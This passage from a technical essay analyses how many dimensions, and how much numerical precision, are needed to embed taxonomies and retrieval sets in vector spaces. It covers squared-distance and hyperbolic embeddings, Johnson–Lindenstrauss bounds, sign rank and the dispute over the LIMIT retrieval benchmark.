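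Some graphs with loops fit exactly too. Adding "aquatic organism" as a second parent of fish raised the minimum distortion for plain distance to at least √2. With squared distance, the extended taxonomy has an exact embedding in which fish has the features "animal" and "aquatic" and no feature of its own. It differs from each parent in one feature and from organism in two, as it should. (A second aquatic animal with the same two parents would make the graph fail Schoenberg's criterion.)

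The 2^m combinations of m independent attributes have an exact squared embedding but need a distortion of √m with plain distance. With n = 2^m items, that distortion is √(log₂ n), which is close to the largest possible gain from squaring. Arora, Lee and Naor prove in *Euclidean distortion and the Sparsest Cut* that n items whose distances have negative type need a distortion of at most order √(log n) · log log n with plain distance.

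For structures other than trees, an exact squared-distance readout need not come from yes-or-no features. *Quantitative nonlinear embeddings into Lebesgue sequence spaces* (2012) recounts Goemans and Linial's conjecture that every distance of negative type matches some ℓ1 distance up to a constant factor. Khot and Vishnoi disproved it with examples whose distortion in ℓ1 grows without limit, though very slowly.

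### The twelve months

The months of the year form a loop of twelve nodes, in which December is next to January. The best embedding for plain distance, a regular 12-gon, has a distortion of 1.55. With squared distance, six coordinates, each 0 or 1, reproduce the loop's distances exactly. The first coordinate is 1 from February to July, the second from March to August, and so on to the sixth, from July to December.

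| Month | Coordinates | Opposite month | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 000000 | July | 111111 |
| February | 100000 | August | 011111 |
| March | 110000 | September | 001111 |
| April | 111000 | October | 000111 |
| May | 111100 | November | 000011 |
| June | 111110 | December | 000001 |

March and October, for example, differ in five coordinates, and the shorter way round the year between them takes five steps. Each feature changes at two opposite points of the year. The first changes between January and February and again between July and August. The shorter way between any two months takes at most six steps, so it cannot include both changes of the same feature. Each step therefore changes a different feature, and the number of differing features always equals the number of steps.

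Doust and Weston (2026), in *Squaring the circle*, describe the general form of this construction. They assign to each point of a circle the half-circle centred on it. If two points are a distance t apart along the circle, their half-circles differ in two arcs of length t, so half the combined length of the arcs equals the distance between the points. A finite set of points needs only a finite number of features. The seven days of the week need one feature for each block of three consecutive days, with coordinates of 0 or 1/√2. Neighbouring days differ in two features, and each contributes ½ to the squared distance.

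A network that stores the months on a flat circle represents plain distance well but squared distance poorly. On a regular 12-gon, the squared distance between months four steps apart is 11.2 times that between neighbouring months, when it should be 4 times, so the distortion of the squared distances is 2.8. The reverse is true of the six half-year features.

### Expanders still need logarithmic distortion

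For expanders, squaring does not change how fast distortion grows. The distortion of a squared-distance readout compares ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² with the graph distance. If we scale f so that no squared distance exceeds the corresponding graph distance, neighbouring nodes have a squared distance of at most 1. By the inequality for expanders in the previous section, the mean squared distance over all pairs is then at most about r/gap, where r is the number of neighbours of each node, regardless of the graph's size. But the mean graph distance is of order log n, so the squared distance of some pair must be too small by a factor of order log n.

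In a graph with a million nodes, ten neighbours per node and a gap of 3.9, the mean graph distance is at least 6.25 and the mean squared distance is at most 2.57, so the distortion for squared distance is at least 2.4. For plain distance, the same method gives at least 3.9. With three neighbours per node and a gap of 0.17, the method gives no useful bound for squared distance at this size, because the upper limit on the mean squared distance is 17.6 and the lower limit on the mean graph distance is 17.4.

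With squared distances, no structure with n items needs distortion of more than order log n. This is because Bourgain's theorem also holds for ℓ1 distance, as *All $S_p$ notions of quantum expansion are equivalent* (2024) recounts, and every ℓ1 distance between finitely many points has an exact squared-Euclidean embedding. Expanders are also unusual. According to *Metric Dichotomies* (2007), essentially all known families of distances that need logarithmic distortion with plain distance are expanders.

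### What squaring gives up

Squaring preserves order, so plain distance in an exact squared embedding still ranks pairs of nodes correctly, and can be used to find which of two nodes is closer to a third. But plain distances don't add up along a path. The m edges of a path become m unit steps, all at right angles to one another, so its ends are only √m apart, or 10 apart for a path of 100 edges.

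An arrangement has to match the distance used to read it. If we read this arrangement with plain distance, the distortion is the square root of the longest distance in the tree. For a complete binary tree of depth 20, this is √40, or about 6.3, while the embedding designed for plain distance has a distortion below 2.6.

Long distances are also more sensitive to error. Tree distances of 1 and 2 correspond to lengths of 1 and 1.41, but distances of 20 and 21 correspond to 4.47 and 4.58. If we square a measured length and round to the nearest whole number, an error of 0.06 is enough to turn 20 into 21, while turning 1 into 2 takes an error of about 0.23.

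A node that lies between two others in the tree does not lie on the straight line between them in activation space. The path from organism to bird turns at a right angle at animal, so the straight line from organism to bird comes no closer to animal than 0.71. Moving an activation along that line therefore never produces the activation for animal.

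## How many dimensions does a hierarchy need?

An exact squared embedding uses one dimension per edge, so a tree with n nodes takes n − 1 dimensions. No exact embedding can use fewer, because its n points are affinely independent. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges its nouns in a hierarchy of about 82,000 nodes. If this hierarchy were a tree, an exact embedding would need about 82,000 dimensions, roughly twenty times as many as LLaMA-2 7B's representations have.

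An approximate copy needs far fewer dimensions, because its directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

### Random directions

Coenen and colleagues call the approximate version a random branch embedding. It replaces the perpendicular unit vector of each node i with a random vector v_i. The d coordinates of v_i are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so its expected squared length is 1.

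How accurate are the squared distances? If u and v are m edges apart, f(u) − f(v) is a sum of m of these vectors, some of them with a minus sign. The signs do not affect the distribution, and the variances add up, so each coordinate of the difference is normal with variance m/d. Therefore

‖f(u) − f(v)‖² = (m/d) · (z_1² + … + z_d²),

where the z_j are independent standard normal variables. Each z_j² has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared distance thus has mean m and variance (m/d)² · 2d = 2m²/d, which gives a standard deviation of

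m√(2/d).

The relative error is √(2/d) at every distance. It is 4.4% for d = 1,024 and 2.2% for d = 4,096.

Coenen and colleagues print a different standard deviation, √(m/2k), and do not define k. Their formula is wrong, since the distribution they derive one step earlier gives m√(2/d). The difference is large for distant nodes. If k stands for d, the printed formula gives a standard deviation of 0.10 for nodes 20 edges apart in 1,024 dimensions. The correct value is 0.88, which makes it hard to tell 20 edges from 19 or 21.

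Vectors of length exactly 1 do slightly better. All edges then have the correct length, and the standard deviation falls to √(2m(m − 1)/d).

### The worst of three billion pairs

Even if the typical error is a few percent, some of the 3.36 billion pairs formed by 82,000 nodes could have much larger errors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 bounds the error for every pair. For any n points in Euclidean space, there is a linear map into O(log n/ε²) dimensions that changes every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

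*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) recounts the proof that a matrix of independent normal entries is such a map with positive probability. For a single pair, the probability of an error above ε is at most 2·exp(−cdε²), where c is a constant. The sum of these bounds over all pairs is less than 1 once d is a large enough multiple of log n/ε², so some matrix keeps the error to at most ε for every pair. When the matrix is applied to the exact embedding of a tree, it sends each edge's unit vector to one of its columns, which is a random vector. The result is the random branch embedding.

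The constants matter for a particular taxonomy. The probability that a squared distance is too large by more than a fraction ε is at most exp(−d(ε − ln(1 + ε))/2), and a shortfall of the same size is even less likely. For 82,000 nodes, summing these bounds gives the following.

| Largest relative error in any squared distance | Dimensions that suffice |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2,500 |
| 15% | 4,300 |
| 10% | 9,400 |
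| 2.5% | 145,000 |

Rounding the squared distance between two nodes to the nearest whole number gives the correct number of edges between them if the error is below ½. With 2,500 dimensions this works for every pair up to 2 edges apart, and with 9,400 for every pair up to 4 edges apart. Guaranteeing it for pairs up to 19 edges apart requires limiting the error to about 2.5%, and the random construction would need more dimensions for that than the exact one. A model of ordinary width can therefore preserve the neighbourhood of every node, but it can preserve long distances only roughly.

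Membership in categories needs less precision. Projecting a node at depth h onto a category's vector, which gives exactly 1 or 0 in the exact embedding, has an error of about √(h/d) in the random one. At depth 20 in 4,096 dimensions the error is 0.07, so a threshold of ½ is seven standard deviations away. Testing all 82,000 nodes against all 82,000 categories takes 6.7 billion comparisons, and the expected number of wrong answers is far below one. (A dot-product readout of ancestry can manage with three dimensions, as the construction for the five-node taxonomy showed.)

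### Can a better map use fewer dimensions?

Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, prove that for almost every useful value of ε, some sets of n points need on the order of log n/ε² dimensions to preserve all pairwise distances to within a relative error of ε. This bound also holds for nonlinear maps.

Those sets need not come from trees, but an older bound by Alon applies directly to a taxonomy. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) describes this bound for the origin and n perpendicular unit vectors, which are exactly the squared embedding of a root with n children. Alon showed that these points need at least on the order of min(n, log n/(ε² log(1/ε))) dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore can't be reduced much further for a category with thousands of direct subcategories.

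Jain closed the remaining gap. For n points in a space of at least n − 1 dimensions, the number of dimensions needed in the worst case is of order

min{n − 1, log(2 + ε²n)/ε²},

and a linear map achieves it. The proof halves the dimension repeatedly. The errors of successive halvings grow geometrically as the dimension falls, so the last one dominates and the total stays below ε. For 82,000 nodes and a 10% error, the logarithm falls from 11.3 to 6.7, but the theorem leaves the constant in front unspecified, so it does not give a width for this case.

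### Too few dimensions

In two or three dimensions, a bushy tree runs out of room. Take a root with L children and an embedding in R^d that shrinks no distance and stretches none by more than a factor of D. With plain distance, every two children are at least 2 apart, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap. Each child is within D of the root, so all of these balls fit inside a ball of radius D + 1. Volume in R^d is proportional to the d-th power of the radius. Hence L ≤ (D + 1)^d, or

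D ≥ L^(1/d) − 1.

For 1,000 leaves in the plane, L^(1/d) is 31.6, so the distortion is at least 30.6. In ten dimensions L^(1/d) is only 2.0, and the bound is a useless 1.0. Counting directions instead of volumes gives a better bound. If the distortion were 2 or less, the directions from the root to any two children would differ by at least 60 degrees. Ten-dimensional space has room for fewer than 600 such directions, too few for 1,000 children, so the distortion must be greater than 2. In 100 dimensions L^(1/d) is 1.07, and lack of volume no longer matters.

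Squared distance has an advantage over plain distance for trees only when there are enough dimensions, and in the plane it performs much worse. With squared distance, the children need to be only √2 apart, but they must be within √D of the root, so the same argument gives D ≥ (L^(1/d) − 1)²/2. For 1,000 leaves in the plane, this bound is 469.

With plain distance, no tree of the star's size is much harder to fit in the plane than the star. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003) prove in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* that every tree with n nodes and edges of length 1 fits in the plane with distortion O(√n), the rate the star requires.

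*Capacity Bounds for Hyperbolic Neural Network Representations of Latent Tree Structures* (Kratsios, Hong and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2023) applies the L^(1/d) bound to neural networks. Adding layers, widening hidden layers or changing the activation function does not avoid the bound, because it holds for any placement of points in the output space. The paper's theorem covers every tree with more than 2^d leaves, which is too broad. A comb, which is a chain of nodes with one leaf attached to each, is a counterexample. If the chain is placed at (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on, with each leaf directly above its node at height 1, neighbouring leaves are 1 apart in the plane and 3 apart in the tree. No pair has a larger ratio, so the distortion is 3 however many leaves the comb has. The bound describes the worst case, which bushy trees such as stars attain.

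### Hyperbolic space

The usual alternative for embedding trees in few dimensions is hyperbolic space, a curved space where volume grows exponentially with radius. In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius r has circumference 2π·sinh(r), which grows by a factor of about e with each unit of radius when r is large. The number of nodes in a branching tree also multiplies at each level, so the hyperbolic plane has room for all of them.

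*Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) analyses Sarkar's construction for placing a tree in the Poincaré disk, a map of the hyperbolic plane onto the inside of a unit circle. Hyperbolic distance from the centre grows without limit towards the edge. The construction puts the root at the centre and its children at equal angles around it, at hyperbolic distance τ. It then reflects the plane so that one child moves to the centre, spaces that child's children around it in the same way, and reflects everything back. Repeating this step places the whole tree.

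The three-child star shows why this works. In flat space its distortion is at least 1.155 at every scale. In the hyperbolic plane, with edges of length 1, two siblings are 1.79 apart instead of the tree's 2, and the distortion is 1.12. With edges of length 5, they are 9.71 apart instead of 10, and the distortion is 1.03. As the edges get longer, the shortest route between two siblings passes closer to their parent relative to the edge length, so long enough edges bring the distortion of any tree as close to 1 as desired.

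Embedding a deep tree in the hyperbolic plane requires high numerical precision. A point at hyperbolic distance r from the centre is only about 2e^(−r) from the boundary of the disk. If each edge of the tree has length 5, a node at depth 20 is less than 10⁻⁴² from the boundary, and a computer needs more than 140 bits to keep it inside the disk. De Sa and colleagues prove that a distortion of 1 + ε in the plane can require on the order of (ℓ/ε)·log(k) bits, where ℓ is the number of edges on the longest path and k is the largest number of edges at any node. Sarkar's construction achieves this rate. The required precision therefore grows much faster with the length of the longest path than with the number of children per node. For WordNet, the construction needs almost 500 bits per coordinate in two dimensions, or 32 bits in ten.

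Kratsios and colleagues prove that a neural network with hyperbolic outputs can represent any finite tree in two dimensions with distortion as close to 1 as desired. The number of parameters does not depend on how close the distortion is to 1. But in their proof, the space becomes more strongly curved as the distortion approaches 1. This has the same effect as lengthening the edges, so low distortion still requires high numerical precision.

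Trained networks do not reach this optimum. In *Why Are Hyperbolic Neural Networks Effective?*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained several types of hyperbolic network in 2 to 16 dimensions on a disease dataset and on the animal part of WordNet. One test was whether each node lay further from the root than its parent. All the networks scored significantly below the direct construction, even when the construction used only 32-bit numbers. Training to classify nodes preserved the hierarchy worst, since it does not require nodes of the same class to be in the right places relative to each other.

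The advantage of hyperbolic space also disappears at a moderate number of dimensions. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, trained Euclidean and hyperbolic embeddings on WordNet's nouns. They scored each embedding by mean average precision, which is 100% if every noun is closer to all of its broader terms than to any other noun.

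| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2.7% | 4.5% | 11.2% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Hyperbolic (Poincaré) | 85.6% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

An influential 2017 paper by Nickel and Kiela reported only 14% for Euclidean embeddings with 50 dimensions. Bansal and Benton suspect that the earlier experiments kept all vectors inside a ball of radius 1, because adding this constraint lowered their own scores to similar levels. Scaling down a finished embedding to fit inside the ball would not change any ranking, so the constraint must have affected training, not what the space can represent.

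The score depends only on rankings, so a score of 92% does not mean that the distances are accurate. A probe of a network's activations can use hyperbolic distance, as some probes of BERT do, but it is then no longer a linear readout.

### Learning a readout from examples

A readout may exist but still be hard to learn. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (Rawal and Vishwanath, 2026) studies how many labelled examples a learner needs. The tree in its analysis has depth R and m children per node, and is embedded in a ball of fixed radius in k-dimensional Euclidean space. At half depth the tree has m^(R/2) branches. If k is small, the ball has too little room to keep them all far apart, so some pair of leaves at least R edges apart in the tree is embedded within a distance proportional to m^(−R/(2k)).

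Any readout that separates these two leaves must change steeply between them. Standard regularisation tends to allow only smooth readouts, and a learner restricted in this way either makes large errors or needs a number of examples exponential in the tree's depth. With a hyperbolic representation, a learner can identify a hidden root-to-leaf path from on the order of mR·log m examples with noisy yes-or-no labels, and no representation can improve on this rate.

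The Euclidean penalty depends on the ratio of depth to dimension. For a binary tree of depth 20, the factor m^(−R/(2k)) is 1/32 in two dimensions, 1/2 in ten and 0.99 in a thousand. At the width of a language model, the theorem gives almost no reason to prefer hyperbolic space for a single tree of ordinary depth.

Rawal and Vishwanath also prove a limit that holds at any width below the number of leaves. Comparisons between sibling branches of a tree with N leaves give N − 1 independent functions on the leaves. Linear readouts of k coordinates can capture, on average, at most k/(N − 1) of the squared size of these functions. For a binary tree with 65,536 leaves in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 6.3%.

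Yet the random branch embedding has a working probe for every category of such a tree. The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. A probe with a threshold works as long as the error on each leaf stays below ½, but squared error sums the small errors over all 65,536 leaves. For a category with few members, this sum is larger than the category's own contribution.

### Many hierarchies in one space

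One tree fits easily in a few thousand dimensions, but a language model may need to represent many hierarchies along with other information. Coenen and colleagues conjecture that BERT divides its activation space into separate linear subspaces for different kinds of information. They identified word senses almost as accurately from a 128-dimensional projection of BERT's activations as from all 768 dimensions (71.2% against 71.3%). The directions used by the projection appeared to be nearly perpendicular to those that encode syntax.

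A distance readout needs this kind of separation. If two hierarchies contribute perpendicular steps to the same activation, their squared distances add, so items that are 2 edges apart in one and 10 in the other have a squared distance of 12. A linear map can remove the second hierarchy and leave the first intact only if their subspaces share no direction, and the dimensions of such subspaces add up to at most d. With a worst-case error of 20%, the random construction therefore fits one hierarchy of WordNet's size into 4,096 dimensions, but not two. An exact copy of a 100-node tree takes only 99 dimensions, so 41 such trees fit. For trees with fewer than about 1,600 nodes, the exact embedding takes fewer dimensions than the random one at 20% error.

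Hierarchies interfere with each other most directly when they classify the same items. Tan and colleagues found that hyperbolic networks represented hierarchies significantly worse when each node belonged to several hierarchies. They attribute this to each node having only one position, which all its hierarchies must share.

Several hierarchies can share the same dimensions when categories are read out as directions, but each additional hierarchy adds noise. Suppose that each of 82,000 items is at depth 20 in five unrelated hierarchies, and that its activation in 4,096 dimensions is the sum of the 100 random edge vectors on its paths. Projecting onto the vector for one category then gives an error with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, so the threshold of ½ is only 3.2 standard deviations away. About 56 of the 82,000 items would cross it by chance, so a probe for a category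 with ten members would flag more false members than true ones.

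## Can a dot product tell which concept contains which?

Distance alone cannot determine which of two concepts in a taxonomy contains the other, because distance is symmetric. Distance and depth together can, and depth can be read out along a direction in the exact squared embedding. A node u is an ancestor of v exactly when the distance between them equals the depth of v minus the depth of u. Otherwise, the distance exceeds this difference by at least 2, so the test tolerates errors below 1. In the random branch embedding with 4,096 dimensions, the typical error for nodes 20 edges apart is 0.44, so the test would fail for some distant pairs.

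A dot-product readout compares a_u·b_v with a threshold and needs no separate measure of depth. For a fixed category u, it is a direction readout with a_u as the probe. A dot-product readout for a taxonomy is therefore a family of probes, one per category, all applied to the same vectors b_v. How many dimensions does such a family need?

### Sign rank

We can write the relation as a matrix M with a row and a column for every node. An entry is +1 if the column's node lies below the row's node, and −1 otherwise. The sign rank of M is the smallest rank of a real matrix that is positive exactly where M is +1. It equals the smallest dimension in which a dot-product readout with threshold zero reproduces the relation.

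To prove this, suppose some vectors a_u and b_v in R^d give scores with the right signs. Let A be the matrix with rows a_u and B the matrix with rows b_v. The score matrix ABᵀ has rank at most d because A has only d columns, so the sign rank is at most d. Conversely, any matrix R of rank r is a product ABᵀ of two matrices with r columns each. If R has the right signs, the rows of A and B are vectors in R^r that give scores with the right signs. A nonzero threshold reduces the required dimension by at most one, because one extra coordinate can subtract the threshold from every score.

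Sign rank can be far below ordinary rank. In a tree whose root has m children, each with one child of its own, the rows for the children and the columns for the grandchildren form an m × m matrix. If correct pairs must score exactly 1 and the others 0, this is the identity matrix, which has rank m. If only the signs of the scores matter, three dimensions are enough for any m.

Two dimensions are not enough once m reaches 5. In the plane, each child's vector a_u defines an open half-plane that must contain its own grandchild's vector and no other. The directions of the two neighbouring grandchildren must therefore be at least 180 degrees apart, measured across the one between them. For five grandchildren, these angles add up to at least 900 degrees. But together they go around the circle exactly twice, which is only 720 degrees. (Gokhale and colleagues use a plain star for this argument, which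 works only if every node counts as its own descendant.)

### Three coordinates for every tree

Gokhale and colleagues prove that three dimensions are enough for every tree, using the same construction as for the five-node taxonomy. The score for (u, v) is (t_u − s_v)(s_v − s_u), where s and t are the times at which a walk through the tree arrives at a node and leaves it. The walk leaves a node only after visiting everything below it, so the arrival-to-departure intervals of any two nodes are either nested or disjoint. The score is therefore positive exactly when v lies below u.

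Three coordinates are enough because, for a fixed u, the score is a quadratic polynomial in s_v. The vector a_u holds the polynomial's three coefficients, and b_v holds s_v, s_v² and 1. The table below gives the scores for all pairs in the five-node taxonomy, with u in the rows and v in the columns.

| | organism | animal | bird | fish | plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
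| animal | −6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −6 |
| bird | −6 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| fish | −20 | −12 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| plant | −56 | −42 | −30 | −12 | 0 |

The six positive scores belong to the six pairs in which the first node contains the second. The argument holds for a tree of any size or depth, so three coordinates also suffice for 82,000 nodes. An exact squared-distance readout, by contrast, requires one dimension per edge.

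### The price in precision

We have to compare the scores with the size of the vectors. With 82,000 nodes, the times run up to 164,000, so we divide them all by 164,000 to keep every coordinate between −2 and 2. This divides every score by 164,000². Before scaling, a descendant scores at least 2, and the score is exactly 2 when a parent's only child is a leaf. After scaling, the smallest positive score is about 7×10⁻¹¹. A node scores exactly 0 with itself, so even a threshold halfway between these two scores is only about 4×10⁻¹¹ from each.

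Language models often store activations as 16-bit numbers, which are much too coarse to distinguish all 164,000 times. Half of the times fall in the range from ½ up to 1, where the standard 16-bit format has 1,024 values, so about 80 consecutive times round to the same value.

The margin of a dot-product readout is the distance from the threshold to the nearest score when no vector is longer than 1. If the margin is γ, an error shorter than γ in either vector cannot change an answer. The margin of the three-coordinate construction shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of nodes.

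No other three-dimensional readout with threshold zero can do much better. Take c categories with one member each. If the margin is positive, a plane through the origin separates each member's vector from all the others. For five or more members, the directions of these vectors are therefore the corners of a convex polygon on the unit sphere. The sides of such a polygon add up to at most 2π, and so do the angles by which it turns at its corners. Some corner therefore has both a short side and a small turning angle, each of order 1/c, so it sticks out only about 1/c² beyond the line between its neighbours. The scores along that line are negative, so the margin is at most of order 1/c².

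### Margin against dimension

More dimensions allow a larger margin. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the dimension for the most demanding case, where every set of k items out of n has its own query vector. All vectors have length 1, and every item in a set must score at least 2γ higher on that set's query than any item outside it.

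The proof compares volumes. Take two different sets S and T, an item i that is only in S and an item j that is only in T. Then a_S·(b_i − b_j) ≥ 2γ and a_T·(b_j − b_i) ≥ 2γ, and adding the two gives

(a_S − a_T)·(b_i − b_j) ≥ 4γ.

Since b_i − b_j has length at most 2, a_S and a_T are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius 1 + γ. The number of sets, C(n, k), is then at most (1 + 1/γ)^d, which gives

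d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

For a million items and γ = 0.1, this is at least 12 dimensions for all pairs, 52 for all sets of ten and 425 for all sets of a hundred.

The margin also has an upper limit that adding dimensions cannot raise. Suppose a readout with threshold zero and margin γ can pick out every set of k items from n, where n is at least 2k. Choose any k items and give each of their vectors a plus or minus sign. Some query scores the plus items at least γ and the minus items at most −γ, so its dot product with the signed sum is at least kγ, and the sum must be at least that long. But the squared length of the sum, averaged over all choices of signs, is k, because the cross terms cancel. Therefore k²γ² ≤ k, and γ is at most 1/√k. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) tightens the limit to about 1/(2√k). Giving every item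 its own axis attains it.

*Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025) uses a random construction to show how many dimensions a readout needs to get close to this ceiling for taxonomies. The query is a specific node, such as "kid's sandals", and the relevant items are that node and everything above it. Each item gets a random unit vector in d dimensions, and each query gets the normalised sum of its relevant items' vectors. This is the random branch embedding, read with dot products. If s items are relevant, each scores about 1/√s. Every other item scores about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The random errors stay below half of 1/√s for all n items once d is a large enough multiple of s·log n.

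For a bushy tree, s is its depth and the dimension stays moderate. For a chain, s can be as large as n. But deep trees do not inherently need that many dimensions. If we number the nodes in depth-first order, the nodes below u form a single run of consecutive numbers. For each of the lengths 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 2^L, where 2^L is at least n, we cut the numbers into blocks of that length and give each block a coordinate. Any run can be split into at most 2L of these blocks. Let a_u have a 1 for each block in u's run, and let b_v have a 1 for each of the L + 1 blocks that contain v. The score is then exactly 1 for descendants of u and 0 for all other nodes, including u. For 82,000 nodes, L is 17, and scaling the vectors to length 1 leaves a margin of about 0.02 at any depth.

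This version has more coordinates than the tree has nodes, but most of them are unnecessary. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if γ is the best margin possible with unlimited dimensions, then on the order of log n/γ² dimensions achieve almost the same margin. Their proof preserves the lengths of weighted averages rather than the scores. A query with margin γ exists exactly when every weighted average of the item vectors, with the irrelevant ones negated, has length at least γ. An average of about 1/γ² of these vectors approximates any such weighted average well, and there are few enough of these approximations for a random projection to preserve all their lengths.

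For a tree of any depth, γ is at least of order 1/log n, so a dimension of order log³ n is enough for a good margin. For all sets of k items, the theorem shows that a dimension of order k·log n is enough. Bangachev and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order k·log(n/k) for any margin close to the ceiling.

### Tests on WordNet

Some WordNet nouns have more than one parent, so the hierarchy is not a tree and the three-coordinate construction does not apply. In the worst case, a directed acyclic graph (DAG) needs dimensions in proportion to its number of nodes, but WordNet is far from the worst case. Gokhale and colleagues remove a few nodes that split the graph into separate parts, give each removed node a coordinate, and repeat this within the parts. They compare this construction with the random one by You and colleagues at finding all ancestors of each of 82,000 nodes. Recall is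 the share of ancestors that a readout finds.

| Dimensions | 64 | 128 | 152 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors (You and colleagues) | 14.4% | 50.9% | – | 86.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Graph splitting (Gokhale and colleagues) | – | – | 100% | – | – | – |
| Trained vectors (You and colleagues) | 92.3% | – | – | – | – | – |

For the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of about 24,000 biological terms, the exact construction needs 492 dimensions, while the random one reaches 96.8% recall with 512. These figures don't measure margin, so they don't show how well each set of vectors would survive noise or rounding. The graph-splitting method uses large constants to let some coordinates override others, and Gokhale and colleagues had to rescale the vectors at every step to keep the computation stable.

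Training found good vectors in fewer dimensions than either construction, but without a guarantee of exact recall. The trained vectors' errors were mostly on distant ancestors. You et al. trained three-dimensional vectors on a tree with four levels and five children per node, and total recall was 66%. Showing distant pairs more often during training raised this only to 70%, because recall on exact matches fell sharply. Training first on all pairs and then only on distant ones raised it to 97%, so the low recall in the first attempt was due to the training method rather than too few dimensions. On WordNet, the same two-stage method raised recall on distant pairs from 19% to 76%.

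### Arbitrary combinations of documents

A taxonomy with n nodes has at most n different sets of descendants. Search is harder because users can ask for almost any combination of documents. Many search engines use an embedding model to turn each query and document into a single vector, then rank the documents by the dot products of their vectors with the query vector. Weller and colleagues argued that the number of dimensions in these vectors limits which combinations of documents such a system can return.

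They first removed the language model and optimised the vectors directly, with k = 2. For each vector dimension d, they increased the number of documents until the optimiser could no longer find vectors that returned every pair correctly. This limit followed a cubic curve in d, which extrapolates to 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

They then built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes apples?". Exactly two documents are relevant to each query. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

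The best embedding models found fewer than 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the work, Promptriever reached 19%, GritLM 16% and Google's Gemini Embeddings about 10%. ModernColBERT, which keeps one vector per token, reached 65%, and the keyword-matching method BM25 nearly 90%. Even when the search covered only the 46 documents that were relevant to some query, E5-Mistral, with 4,096 dimensions, put only 29.5% of the documents relevant to each query in its top two and 85.2% in its top twenty, on average.

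Several controls help to locate the cause:

- The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received them in one prompt with the 46 documents, so the questions themselves are easy.
- Replacing the liked items in the small version with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and that of the embedding model Qwen3 by 39%. BM25's advantage therefore depends on exact word matches.
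- Fine-tuning an embedding model on similar queries about other items raised recall in the top ten to at most 2.8%. Fine-tuning on the test queries themselves raised it to over 98%, even with 32 dimensions.
- Directly optimised vectors solved the 46-document version in only 12 dimensions.

The last two controls are evidence against dimension as the explanation. The models had up to 4,096 dimensions for a task that can be solved with 12, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models' failure on the small version suggests other weaknesses.

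### Is dimension the barrier?

Without a margin, the dimension needed to pick out any set of k documents does not depend on the total number of documents. The proof extends the quadratic for trees to higher degrees. Each document i gets a different number t_i and the vector (1, t_i, t_i², …, t_i^(2k)). A query vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 2k, and its score for document i is the polynomial's value at t_i. To pick out k documents, the polynomial must be positive at their k numbers and negative at the rest. This takes at most 2k sign changes, which a polynomial of degree 2k can have. For example, if six documents have the numbers 1 to 6, −(x − 1.5)(x − 2.5)(x − 4.5)(x − 5.5) is positive at 2 and 5 and negative at the other four.

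Therefore 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, so five are enough for every pair of documents, however many documents there are. Bangachev and colleagues recount the proof that fewer dimensions are not enough when the threshold is zero and there are at least 3k + 1 documents. A tree needs only three dimensions because each node's descendants, however many there are, are consecutive in the order of arrival.

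S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the 2k + 1 result in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* to argue that dimension alone cannot explain the failures on LIMIT. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*. They prove that 2k dimensions suffice if each query can have its own threshold, and attribute the failures to the difficulty of learning the right vectors. Weller and colleagues originally based their theory on sign rank. In the revised version of their paper, they note that the sign rank depends only on k and replace that argument with the bound that includes a margin.

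The polynomial construction has the same weakness as the three coordinates for trees. For pairs from 50,000 documents in five dimensions, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee is about 7×10⁻²¹, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limited numerical precision could make the construction unusable. But even if we require a reasonable margin, dimension does not explain LIMIT. With γ = 0.1, the bound by Weller and colleagues requires only nine dimensions for all pairs from 50,000 documents. The dimension that suffices for a nearly optimal margin also grows only logarithmically with the number of documents.

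The cubic curve from the optimisation experiment seems to reflect the training objective more than the geometry. Weller and colleagues trained their vectors with InfoNCE, a standard loss function for embedding models. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss and obtained a positive margin in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The sigmoid loss checks each query–document pair separately against a threshold. InfoNCE, in the form they analyse, compares each relevant document with all the others, including the other relevant one. It therefore penalises unequal scores for two relevant documents even when both are above the threshold. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler system, in which they fixed each query vector as the average of its documents' vectors and so had fewer numbers to optimise. The dimension they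 needed grew at most logarithmically with the number of documents.

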